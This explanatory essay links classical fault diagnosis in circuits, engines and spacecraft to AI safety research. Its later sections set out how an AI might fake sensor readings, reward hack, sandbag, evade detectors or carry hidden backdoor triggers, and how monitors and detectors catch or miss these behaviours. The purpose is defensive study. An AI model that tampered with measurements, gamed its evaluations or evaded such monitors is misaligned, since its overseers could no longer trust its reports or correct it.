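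The input readings could also be wrong. If the 3 at input A also came from a sensor, and A were really 2, then M1 would correctly output 4 and F would be 10. The builder has to decide which readings to doubt, and each additional sensor doubles the number of candidates.

Probabilities can help rank the diagnoses. If sensors failed 5% of the time and the other parts 1%, {SF} would be about five times as probable as {A1} or {M1}, but that would only be a reason to check SF first.

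### Telling a broken sensor from a broken part

A second sensor, SF2, on the same output can help check SF. If SF2 displays 12 while SF displays 10, {SF} is the only single-fault diagnosis. Any other diagnosis requires SF2 and something else to be broken. If SF2 also displays 10, {SF} is no longer a diagnosis, and explaining the readings by sensor faults alone requires both SF and SF2 to be broken.

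Extra hardware isn't always necessary, because the description may already relate quantities that different sensors measure. Engineers call such a relation *analytical redundancy*. In the device, M2 contributes equally to both outputs, so F − G should equal A × C − C × E whatever M2's output is. Since A and E are both 3, F and G should be equal. A *residual* is the difference between the sensor readings and what such a relation requires.

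| Relation | Residual | Components that can disturb it |
|---|---|---|
| F = A × C + B × D | −2 | M1, M2, A1, SF |
| G = B × D + C × E | 0 | M2, M3, A2, SG |
| F − G = A × C − C × E | −2 | M1, M3, A1, A2, SF, SG |

The two non-zero residuals correspond to the two conflicts. A single fault in M1, A1 or SF would disturb the first and third relations but not the second, which is the pattern we see. The zero in the second row doesn't rule out a fault in M2, because another fault could have cancelled its error.

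A sensor on X would separate M1 from the other two suspects. But no relation can separate A1 from SF, because only SF uses A1's output. The readings can distinguish these two only if we measure F again or know something about how each of them fails.

A sensor in the middle of the device is easier to check, because a physical fault passes its effects on and a sensor fault usually doesn't. Suppose a sensor on Y displays 4 instead of 6. If M2 really put out 4, both outputs should drop to 10. If both stay at 12, the sensor is the likely culprit. (This reasoning needs more care when a control system acts on the reading, because a sensor fault then has physical effects too.)

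*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) applies a similar idea to outliers in data. In one of its examples, X influences W and Y, and Y influences Z. An outlier fits the usual relations between X and W and between Y and Z, but not the one between X and Y. This suggests that Y really changed, because an error in recording Y should also have disrupted the relation between Y and Z. In this paper, a "mechanistic anomaly" is a change in how one variable causes another, unlike ARC's sense of an unusual computation inside a network.

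Knowing how sensors fail also helps. If SF has drifted by −2, its reading will be 2 too low whatever the inputs. If M1 has the stuck bit from the earlier example, the error will be −C when A is odd and zero when A is even, so a few tests with different inputs would distinguish the two faults.

Nyberg's *A Generalized Minimal Hitting-Set Algorithm to Handle Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* gives each sensor four modes: no fault, gain fault (the reading is off by a factor), bias (it is off by a constant) and unknown fault. In one example, tests show that sensors 1 and 2 are not both normal, and that sensor 2 is neither normal nor biased. Sensor 2 must therefore have a gain fault or an unknown fault. Either would explain the first result, so there is no reason to suspect sensor 1. Nyberg adds that normal operation looks the same as a very small bias, so evidence that rules out a bias must also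 rule out normal operation.

### A fleet of vehicles

Nyberg also reports results for this kind of diagnosis on real engines, starting with the electronics that drive the fuel injectors of a six-cylinder engine. These have 52 built-in tests and six drivers with eight modes each, which gives 262,144 combinations of modes. In the case he works through, five tests fail, which leaves 31,960 diagnoses. Of these, 27 are preferred, meaning that no other diagnosis puts every component in an equally good or better mode.

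His program found the 27 in 11.4 seconds. *Structured residuals*, the standard method in control engineering, took 8,198 seconds. This method compares the pattern of test results with a table of the patterns that each combination of faults could produce, and the table becomes enormous once it includes multiple faults.

Nyberg then ran the program on the control unit of an engine with 150 components and 450 tests. More than 40 vehicles drove over 200,000 kilometres in total, with some faults the researchers had introduced and others that occurred naturally. Finding all the preferred diagnoses took less than 50 milliseconds on average and never more than half a second. Few tests usually fail at once, so the program had few conflicts to process, although the number of possible diagnoses can grow exponentially.

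These results show that the method is fast enough to run in a vehicle. Nyberg doesn't report how often the diagnoses were correct, or how often the program confused a faulty sensor with a faulty part.

### Sensors that agree on a wrong value

A second sensor is useful because two sensors rarely break at the same time and in the same way. If every part fails independently with probability 0.01, {SF, SF2} starts out about a hundred times less probable than {A1}. A shared cause of failure makes the double fault more probable, as it did when M2 and A2 could overheat together. If the two sensors share a power supply, and SF2 fails 20% of the time when SF does, {SF, SF2} is only about five times less probable than {A1}. Engineers can make shared failures less likely by using sensors of different types with separate power supplies.

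Deliberate falsification is harder to handle. Suppose M1 is broken, so F is 10, but someone makes both SF and SF2 display 12. Every reading is now consistent with a working device, so the only minimal diagnosis is the empty set. Anyone with the system description can calculate the readings a working device would produce.

Adding one working sensor may not be enough to get the right diagnosis. If SF3 displays the true value of 10, its reading contradicts the other two, so the program detects a fault. But {SF3} is the only single-fault diagnosis. The correct diagnosis, {M1, SF, SF2}, is also minimal, but if components fail independently with probability 0.01, it is about ten thousand times less probable, so the program would recommend replacing SF3, the only sensor that works.

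### The diamond in the vault

ARC's main example is about falsified readings. A diamond sits in a vault with several cameras, and a machine-learning model predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. Its developers want to use these predictions to choose a plan that protects the diamond. They could pick a plan for which the model predicts that the diamond will still be on camera, but it could appear there either because it is still in the vault or because someone has tampered with the cameras.

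A broken sensor in a circuit gives a wrong reading, but in the vault the model correctly predicts that a tampered camera will show a diamond. Checking its predictions against the cameras would therefore not reveal the tampering, so ARC looks at the mechanisms behind the predictions instead.

More cameras make tampering harder. A convincing fake picture of a diamond already has to get millions of pixels right, and ARC points out that the views from different angles also have to agree over time. But a sufficiently capable AI could satisfy all these constraints.

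ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a way to get the benefit of more sensors without installing them all. Developers would install randomly chosen sensors in different ways and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. People could then ask what many hypothetical sensors would show, which would give them the best chance of noticing tampering. One worry is that the model's answers may not be reasonable for sensors that don't exist.

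### The camera and the pressure plate

ARC's two-sensor proposal uses redundancy differently, to avoid false alarms when the AI defends the diamond in a clever way. The diamond now sits on a pressure plate, and both the plate and the camera indicate that it is undisturbed. Whether nobody tries to steal the diamond or the AI stops a thief, the two readings have a common cause, which is that the diamond is safe. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors, the common cause is the tampering. ARC wants to identify "the diamond is safe" as the usual common cause of the readings, without anyone having to define it.

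The behaviour to explain is now that both sensors look normal. The proposal adds a condition to ARC's detection rule that a plausibly good sub-explanation must also account for the camera reading and the plate reading separately on the new input. Among the sub-explanations that meet this condition, the search still looks for one that leaves as much of the correlation between the two readings as possible unexplained.

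A small calculation of my own shows how this works. Let s be the effect of the diamond's safety on each reading and t the effect of tampering, both measured as deviations from their averages. Each reading deviates from its own average by s + t, so the product of the two deviations is

(s + t)² = s² + 2st + t².

Suppose s and t are independent on the trusted set, with variances of 1 and 0.0005. The average of this product is the covariance of the two readings, 1.0005. The s² term contributes nearly all of the covariance and the t² term only about 0.05%, so with ε = 0.001 a sub-explanation may leave out t² but not s².

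On a new input with s = 0 and t = 2, tampering produces both readings. A sub-explanation can account for each reading by keeping the effects of tampering on the camera and the plate, but still omit t², which here is the whole product of 4. This leaves the correlation unexplained, so the rule flags the input.

With the clever defence, s = 2 and t = 0. To account for the two readings, the sub-explanation has to include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, which was never needed on the trusted set, as well as the s² term it already had to include. Together these explain the correlation, so the rule doesn't flag the defence. Without the added condition, the search could have dropped that link and raised a false alarm.

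The proposal assumes that the search can divide an explanation of the model's behaviour, keeping the effect of tampering on each sensor while dropping its effect on the correlation between them. ARC thought this looked plausible for cumulant propagation. The proposal also assumes that tampering contributes very little to the correlation on the trusted set, and that the usual common cause of the two readings is the diamond's safety.

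I think the last assumption is the most fragile. Suppose the thief leaves a fake with the right appearance and weight. Both readings then have a common cause again, the presence on the plate of an object that looks and weighs like a diamond. If that is also the common cause in ordinary cases, the rule has identified the wrong fact. ARC's suggested test in a simulated grid avoids this difficulty because different objects cause the false readings. Diamond-coloured objects are pushed in front of the cameras, and an object with a diamond's weight is pushed onto the plate later. ARC expects the real world to offer many more relations than these two sensors do, and the extra relations might rule out the fake.

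Nobody has built the two-sensor detector. ARC wrote in 2022 that it had "mostly put it on the backburner" until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

### The measurement-tampering benchmark

The first experiments on this problem came a year later from Redwood Research. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets that allowed for what they called fake positives, cases in which several measurements were all positive although the outcome they were supposed to measure had not occurred. A trusted set contained only easy cases with correct measurements. A larger untrusted set contained some fake positives, but the training data did not identify them.

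The vault in the diamond dataset is a short Python program. A list holds a Diamond object, and code for a protector and a robber then changes the list or the functions that inspect it. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but the hardness measurement still passes because a rock of the same hardness remains, and the other two pass because the protector has replaced the functions behind them.

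The other datasets contain stories in which an AI may deceive an auditor about its profits, instructions for modifying a text, and functions that may be wrong but still pass their tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first one will pass if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, and then tried to get it to separate real positives from fake ones. Their most successful technique, *probing for evidence of tampering*, uses cases where one measurement is positive and another negative, which probably means somebody has interfered. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also recognise tampering that had made every measurement falsely positive.

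On the diamond dataset, this reached an AUROC of 0.93. A second classifier, trained to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, reached 0.91. The researchers used only the distribution of scores to choose thresholds meant to let through 5% of the fake positives, and the thresholds actually let through 3.8% and 3.5%. The paper is inconsistent about how good these results are. According to its main text, no technique came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, but according to its summary table, four did.

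Another technique, *exclusion fine-tuning*, resembles ARC's two-sensor proposal. The model learns to predict each measurement on all the data. It also learns to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but this part of the training leaves out untrusted cases in which they all are. The model might then learn how tampering affects each measurement without learning to associate tampering with all of them being positive. The technique reached 0.89 on the diamonds. But a simpler version that also skipped training on individual measurements in those cases reached 0.90, so Roger and colleagues doubt that the technique works for the intended reason.

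Results on the other datasets were worse. Probing for evidence of tampering was the best technique on the stories, though it was far from perfect. It also beat the simple baselines on the text instructions. No technique beat the baselines on the functions. In the last two datasets, inconsistent measurements are weak evidence of tampering. For example, a function with an innocent mistake often passes some tests and fails others.

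Even the diamond results come from a simplified test. The evaluation left out cases in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it, and these were common. The models were also small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

### Later work

Later research has mostly measured related things. For example, the quirky-model experiments of Johnston and colleagues involved no sensors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes using influence functions to compare a new input with trusted ones. These functions estimate how strongly the model's behaviour on two inputs depends on the same weights. In the vault, the method would check whether a prediction of an undisturbed diamond relies on the same weights as in trusted cases.

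METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released 10,919 transcripts of agents based on 21 AI models working on 403 software and research tasks. Some agents reward hacked, meaning they got a good score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting the way it was scored. The best monitors were language models prompted to read the transcripts. They detected reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.96 and sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, with an AUROC of 0.91. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught 80% to 90% of the cases when they could also read the agents' reasoning, where it was available.

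Those figures are encouraging, since making tests pass by interfering with them is both reward hacking and measurement tampering. But the monitors had a record of the agent's actions and often its reasoning, which is much more information than a camera and a pressure plate provide. We also can't tell from these results how well the monitors would do against an agent that tried to keep its reasoning and actions from looking suspicious.

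### Tampering that survives selection

A random sensor fault is no more likely to produce a believable value than any other. If a broken sensor is equally likely to display any of 16 values, two broken sensors will agree only one time in 16. Failed tampering also leaves inconsistencies. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that hacks only one of two cameras, making their footage obviously inconsistent. Tampering that succeeds completely leaves no such inconsistency.

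Selecting plans by their readings removes only the failures that show up in those readings. Suppose a planner considers many plans, of which 1% protect the diamond, 0.1% fake every reading, and the rest leave at least one bad reading. If it keeps only the plans whose readings are all good, one in eleven of the remaining plans is a fake. An extra sensor helps only if the tampering misses it, and a longer search may find a plan that fakes that sensor's reading too.

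Training an AI on the readings has the same effect. Roger and colleagues warn that it could produce many cases of complete tampering and honest success but very few inconsistent cases in between, which their best technique needs as training data. They suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the AI with a weaker penalty for inconsistent readings and run it in a safer environment.

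It is unclear whether a detector trained on such examples would recognise more skilful tampering. In the diamond dataset, partial and complete tampering are built from the same hand-written actions, so evidence from one should apply to the other. An AI that had learned to avoid detection might use quite different methods. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets in which nothing was trying to evade the detector, and they left testing against evasion to future work.

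## Intermittent faults and rarely triggered behaviours

De Kleer and Williams assume that a component's behaviour doesn't change over time, so GDE treats every reading as permanent. A worn part that fails only some of the time violates this assumption.

Suppose a technician reads F = 10 on the multiplier-adder device and, a minute later with the same inputs, reads G = 12. GDE found the conflict {A1, A2, M1, M3} by inferring Y = 4 from F and using that value to predict G. But if M2 is intermittent, Y could have been 4 during the first reading and 6 during the second, so the contradiction disappears and {M2} becomes a diagnosis. A later reading of X = 6 shows only that M1 was working at that moment, and M1 could still have caused the wrong value at F a minute earlier.

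### How much a correct output counts

De Kleer's *Diagnosing Multiple Persistent and Intermittent Faults* (2009) extended GDE to intermittent faults by attaching a time to every value and giving each component two probabilities. These are the prior probability that the component is defective and the probability, g, that a defective component behaves correctly when observed. In one example, a printer's roller has one chance in 100,000 of being worn, and a worn roller malfunctions one time in 100, so g is 0.99.

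A sound component always behaves correctly and a defective one does so with probability g, so each clean run multiplies the odds of a defect by g. If the prior probability of a defect is 1% and g is 0.9, twenty clean runs multiply the odds by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, which lowers the probability of a defect to about 0.12%.

| g | Probability of a defect after 20 clean runs | Clean runs needed to cut the odds tenfold |
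|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.12% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.82% | 230 |
| 0.999 | 0.98% | 2,302 |

The last row matches a printer that leaves one page in 1,000 blank. De Kleer, Kuhn and colleagues (2009) mention this case in *Continuously estimating persistent and intermittent failure probabilities* as a fault rare enough to be very hard to isolate but too frequent to accept.

A clean reading is evidence against a fault only if the fault could have changed the reading. If the reading would be the same whether or not the component made an error, its likelihood given the fault is g + (1 − g) = 1, and the odds of a fault do not change.

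De Kleer's main example is a binary full adder whose inputs are all 0. Its carry output should be 0 but is 1, so the fault is equally likely to be in either of two AND gates or in the OR gate they feed. With g = 0.9, ten correct readings at the first AND gate lower the probability that it is faulty from 0.33 to 0.15, whereas the original GDE would have ruled it out after one.

If the OR gate is faulty, the technician can identify it only by elimination, because the AND gates never give a wrong output. A technician who alternates between the AND gates needs about 55 clean readings to raise the OR gate's probability to 0.9. A faulty AND gate usually produces a wrong reading much sooner. Averaged over the possible faults, de Kleer's program needed 22.2 readings and identified the wrong gate 5% of the time, within its 10% limit.

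He also ran the program on the ISCAS85 circuits, again with one fault and g = 0.9. The table gives the average number of readings.

| Circuit | Gates | Persistent fault | Intermittent fault, 10% error allowed | Intermittent fault, 1% error allowed | Actual error at the 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c17 | 6 | 2.7 | 29 | 45 | 0.5% |
| c432 | 160 | 5.5 | 94 | 119 | 3% |
| c499 | 201 | 5.4 | 106 | 126 | 4% |
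| c880 | 384 | 5.3 | 79 | 104 | 2% |

Even with a 10% error allowance, diagnosing intermittent faults took roughly 10 to 20 times as many readings as diagnosing persistent ones. The program also missed its 1% target on the three larger circuits.

These experiments assume that g is known, but it seldom is. De Kleer shows how to estimate it for single faults by counting how often a suspect could have been working correctly and how often it must have failed. With no initial knowledge of g, the average number of readings for the full adder rises from 22 to 39.

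### Parts that fail only in combination

A fault can also look intermittent because it depends on two parts at once. Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu describe a candy bar production line in *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults*. One machine leaves a tiny rip in the wrapper, and the next has a small protrusion that sometimes catches on the rip and destroys the bar. Neither defect causes a problem alone. Ordinary diagnosis would label both machines faulty, although repairing either one would solve the problem.

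In one worked example, a job that uses components A and B fails, a job that uses B and C succeeds, and a job that uses only A succeeds. If faults are persistent and components don't interact, the second job shows that B and C work, and the third shows that A works, so no faulty component could explain the first failure. Either a component is failing intermittently, or A and B work separately but not together.

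Kuhn and colleagues apply Reiter's approach to the assumptions themselves. Their program starts by assuming that there is only one fault, that it is persistent and that it involves no interaction, and drops one of these assumptions only when the results contradict them. In the example, allowing several faults wouldn't help, because the successful jobs already rule out all three components.

Interactions make the search much larger. Three components have seven non-empty combinations, each of which could be faulty or not, so there are 128 possible diagnoses instead of 8. Kuhn and colleagues worked on a fast printer with many alternative paper paths, and their program keeps only a compact summary of past jobs. It may therefore need more jobs to locate a fault, but a printer that handles hundreds of sheets a minute can supply them.

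### Software bugs that come and go

Treating software bugs as intermittent works well, even though most programs give the same output whenever they receive the same input. In *spectrum-based* diagnosis, a tool records only which parts of a program each test ran and whether the test passed. Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a line that divides x by 10 when it should divide by 15, discarding the remainder. For x = 15 both divisions give 1, so the test passes. For x = 20 the line gives 2 instead of 1. The bug looks intermittent because the tool does not record the value of x.

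Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2009), in *A New Bayesian Approach to Multiple Intermittent Fault Diagnosis*, use the test results to estimate g, the probability that a test passes even though it ran the faulty line. If a faulty line ran in four tests and one failed, the probability of those results is g³(1 − g). This is highest at g = 3/4, so the estimate is 3/4.

With two suspects, the method has to divide the blame. Suppose line 1 ran without line 2 in one failing test and one passing test, line 2 ran without line 1 in one passing test, and both ran in another failing test. The probability of these results is

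g₁ × g₂ × (1 − g₁) × (1 − g₁g₂).

The maximum is at g₁ = 1/3 and g₂ = 1. This attributes both failures to line 1, with no evidence that line 2 ever went wrong.

Abreu and colleagues tested their program, BARINEL, on the Siemens suite of small C programs and a larger program called space. They measured wasted effort, the share of the program that a programmer following the ranking would inspect without finding a bug. These are some of the results for programs with five bugs.

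| Program | Faults treated as persistent | Better of two earlier intermittent methods | BARINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| print_tokens2 | 30.8% | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| schedule | 28.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| space | 34.3% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| tcas | 28.7% | 30.5% | 30.7% |

Most of the gain comes from allowing for intermittency at all, and better estimates of g add a smaller improvement on some programs. Neither helps with tcas, which has almost no branches, so nearly every test runs the same lines and the record contains little information about which of them is wrong. The choice of tests also matters. Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues report needing up to 80% fewer tests when their program picks the most informative test each time than when the order is random.

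### One input in a million

Suppose a neural network misbehaves on one input in a million. If testers draw inputs at random from the distribution the network will receive in use, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about three million runs, so testers need about that many clean runs to rule out such a rate at 95% confidence. A network that misbehaves half as often could easily pass the same tests and would still cause about 500 incidents in a billion uses.

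The arithmetic is the same as for a worn roller with g = 0.999999, but an intermittent part can behave differently even when all the known inputs stay the same, so repeating a test provides new evidence. A trained trigger, by contrast, is part of a fixed function of the input. (Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, but the input still fixes the probabilities.) Running one harmless prompt a million times therefore provides almost no evidence about what other prompts would do.

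De Kleer draws a similar distinction for circuits. Two wires may touch and make a gate look intermittent, but the apparent randomness disappears once the model includes the connection. Other faults are random at any level of detail, and his method is meant for those.

By this standard, a rarely triggered behaviour comes from a persistent fault that most inputs don't expose. M1's stuck bit, which matters only when A is odd, was a simple case. GDE can handle such faults because de Kleer and Williams don't assume that a faulty part misbehaves on every input. A few varied tests would expose the stuck bit. But a trigger of ten random lower-case letters is one of about 141 trillion possible strings, so three million random tests would almost certainly miss it.

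Someone who plants a trigger can also choose one that tests are unlikely to contain, then supply it whenever they like, so the behaviour's rarity on random inputs offers no protection. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for telling poisoned language models from clean ones, includes varied triggers. Some of its models react to a single added word or to a statement that the year is 2027. Others react to any of several ways of referring to Joe Biden, or to prompts written in Gen-Z slang, and neither of these triggers is a single string that a tester could find.

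### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A *backdoor* is a modification that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. In 2022 ARC proposed backdoor detection as a test problem for mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers train a network to do a task on a clean dataset and to output large numbers on a separate backdoor dataset. The detector has access to the clean dataset. Given a new input that produces a large output, it has to determine whether the backdoor caused that output. ARC liked this problem because it involves two clearly different mechanisms and the researchers know which one produced each output. Researchers can make the problem much harder by requiring the defender to commit to a detection method before the attacker designs the backdoor.

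In competitions such as the Trojan Detection Challenge, participants receive a model without the triggering input and must decide whether it contains a backdoor, or reconstruct the trigger. ARC expected recognising an attack to be "radically easier" than this. The attacker has already supplied the trigger, so the detector doesn't have to search trillions of strings for it, and has to examine only one computation, in which the backdoor is active.

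There is also a theoretical reason to prefer the easier task. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 construction by Goldwasser and others that uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor. Under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who never sees a trigger cannot efficiently tell the altered model from the original, even with full access to its weights.

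A detector that looks for triggers as inputs arrive has to check every input, and when triggers are rare, most of its alarms will probably be false.

### The limits of defence

Christiano and colleagues study detection on arrival as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a class of functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from the class.
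2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The trigger in the second step must be random. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 at x* and an f* that outputs 1 at some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function from the class and an input on which it outputs 0, so the two cases would look alike.

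For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's *VC dimension*, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The highest success probability the defender can guarantee is roughly 1 − dε, up to a constant factor, and never less than one half. Near-certain detection is therefore possible only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

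A defender can't do better, because an attacker could use only d such inputs, all equally likely, and label them at random. Changing the label of x* affects a fraction 1/d of the inputs and produces another random-looking set of labels, so the defender can't tell the two sets apart.

The defender predicts the original function's output at x* from examples of other inputs and their outputs, and raises an alarm if the actual output is different. The examples come from a function that may already have a backdoor, so the sample has to be small enough to avoid most of the altered inputs. If d = 1,000 and ε is one in a million, a sample of 250,000 contains no altered input at least 78% of the time, and a prediction from that many correct examples is wrong at most 0.4% of the time on average. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so that the contaminated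 samples don't determine the result.

The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so for a large model this guarantee would cover only backdoors that are triggered extremely rarely. But the attacker in the proof uses functions that memorise random labels. Real networks are much more regular, so the theorem doesn't show that detection must fail in practice.

Limited computing time is a further obstacle. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples also has an efficient defence. But they also show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. An attacker can scramble the circuit so that the defender can't recognise the exception even when given the trigger. Winer worries that the same kind of scrambling could make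 weights impossible to analyse.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a more hopeful case. If all inputs are equally likely, there is a defence for polynomial-size trees that takes only as long as running the tree once, so defending such a tree is easier than learning it. ARC would like something similar for neural networks, whose structure might reveal a backdoor without the need to relearn the whole function. I don't think we can infer much from either theorem about whether this will work, because a trained network is neither a small decision tree nor a deliberately scrambled circuit.

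### Detectors tested in 2025 and 2026

Finding triggers in advance is harder, but there has been some progress. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract memorised poisoning examples from a model and look for recurring strings. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of 41 with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. By the same calculation as for rare triggers, the false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

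*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) introduces a method that ranks every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the suspect model's weights, without running the model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The method succeeded on none of the 16 backdoors that the attacker designed with it in mind.

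Detectors that try to recognise a trigger when it arrives range from mediocre to nearly perfect. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, have reached an AUROC above 0.99 on *sleeper agents*, models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Those models were built for the experiment, and the result may not carry over to others. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tested detectors on several kinds of backdoor without retraining them for each. A linear probe transferred only moderately well. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder did better, with AUROCs from 0.780 on Qwen3-14B to 0.868 on Gemma-3-12B-IT. These scores suggest that triggered behaviours share a common pattern, but they are far too low for picking out one input in a million.

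*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives for a detector that looks for changes in the meaning of a model's answers. The paper describes the system as ready for production, but it leaves for future work any tests on several models, on other kinds of backdoor, or on more than 1,000 responses.

Functional attribution, which checks whether a new input relies on the same weights as trusted inputs, has the strongest results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, all the methods compared exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. On a more complex, context-dependent trigger, functional attribution was nearly perfect, while Mahalanobis distance and another activation-based detector performed close to chance.

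Training a model to evade a detector can defeat methods that read activations. Functional attribution still worked perfectly on a model trained to evade such methods, but that model wasn't trained to evade functional attribution.

Activation-based detectors may also struggle because a backdoor doesn't necessarily have parts of its own. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied triggers that make a model switch languages. It compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in determining the output language. The two sets shared three to six heads (overlap scores of 0.18 to 0.43). A detector that only checks which parts are active could easily mistake a triggered switch for an ordinary one.

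Success with backdoors may also not carry over to an AI that turns on its developers. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner considers detecting a trigger when it arrives more tractable than extracting it, and arguably sufficient. But he notes that a backdoored model has usually practised its bad behaviour in training, whereas a scheming model might first behave badly when it matters. This affects which defences make sense. For example, further training on trusted data is a decent way to remove a backdoor, but a scheming model would already have behaved well on that kind of data.

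## Designed components and trained networks

Programs that trace faults in circuits, printers and engines depend on the device's design, which supplies a fixed list of parts, a rule for how each part behaves, a record of how the parts are connected, and a standard for correct behaviour.

Even for hardware, someone has to turn the design into a model, and the model can leave things out, as in a well-documented case involving a NASA spacecraft.

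### Livingstone on Deep Space One

In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft Deep Space One for two test periods. It had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and Livingstone, which diagnosed faults and suggested recoveries. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that Livingstone received the commands going to the hardware, along with sensor readings that other software had sorted into ranges such as low, nominal and high. It then searched for the most likely combination of component modes consistent with the commands and readings, using a method that followed de Kleer and Williams.

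Livingstone's model covered 57 components of 12 kinds. The table shows half of the kinds.

| Component | Number | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 12 | on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off, unknown |
| Switch sensor | 12 | nominal, stuck on, stuck off, unknown |
| Thruster valve | 8 | nominal, stuck closed, unknown |
| Remote terminal (links a device to the data bus) | 6 | nominal, two kinds of recoverable failure, unknown |
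| Current sensor | 3 | nominal, unknown |
| Power bus | 3 | nominal |

Ten of the 12 kinds had an unknown mode, like the one in Sherlock. The power buses had no failure mode, because the team considered a bus failure too unlikely and too fatal to be worth diagnosing.

Livingstone's designers also left physical detail out of the model on purpose. A switch can stick because its driver has failed or because too much current has welded it shut. If both causes look the same and call for the same recovery, Livingstone doesn't need to distinguish them.

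The specialists in Livingstone's reasoning software wrote its models of every spacecraft subsystem, while the planner and executive teams wrote their own models. Bernard and colleagues think this made sense for a first attempt, but it meant that anyone who wanted to learn how one subsystem worked had to ask three people. They recommend tools that would let spacecraft engineers write the models themselves. They also found the models hard to check, because different parts could rest on unstated, conflicting assumptions.

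The team tested Livingstone in flight by feeding it false readings that imitated faults, including a camera switch that would not turn off, a loss of communication on the data bus, and a thruster valve stuck closed. In the valve test, Livingstone could infer from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two valves had stuck, but not which one. This was enough, because the same change of control mode would deal with either.

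Two real problems also occurred. On the second day, the executive failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule because two parts of its code were each waiting for the other. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that this had not happened once in thousands of opportunities on the ground. In the second test period, a message about the state of the ion engine was lost on its way to Remote Agent, making its estimate of that state wrong. The error was harmless, and the team reported that the experiment had met all its objectives.

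Neither problem came from a component on Livingstone's list, which covered the spacecraft's hardware but not the executive's code or the software that carried the messages. An unknown mode can represent an unforeseen failure only in a listed component.

*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, credits Remote Agent with supplying a list of possible reasons for the first problem. The technical report describes a smaller contribution, in which telemetry showed that the program was still running but had stopped executing its plan. This helped the engineers rule out some explanations and find the bug themselves.

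The flight showed that model-based diagnosis could run on a working spacecraft. It provides much less evidence about how well diagnosis handles unforeseen hardware faults, since the team had planned for the simulated faults.

### Connections that are not in the design

The stray connections that Davis calls *bridge faults* cause the same difficulty in a circuit, because Reiter's theory requires "a fixed, a priori enumeration" of the components that might fail.

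A bridge fault can mislead a diagnostician even when the readings are accurate. Suppose all five components of the multiplier-adder device work, but a stray connection holds the wire for the middle bit of X at 0. This changes X from its correct value of 6 (110 in binary) to 4 (100). The outputs are then F = 10 and G = 12, which give the usual four minimal diagnoses, each of which wrongly identifies at least one working component as faulty.

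Another measurement, X = 4, makes the wrong answer look more certain because it leaves {M1} as the only minimal diagnosis. The technician replaces M1, but the stray connection is still there, so the readings stay the same and the program must diagnose the new multiplier as broken too.

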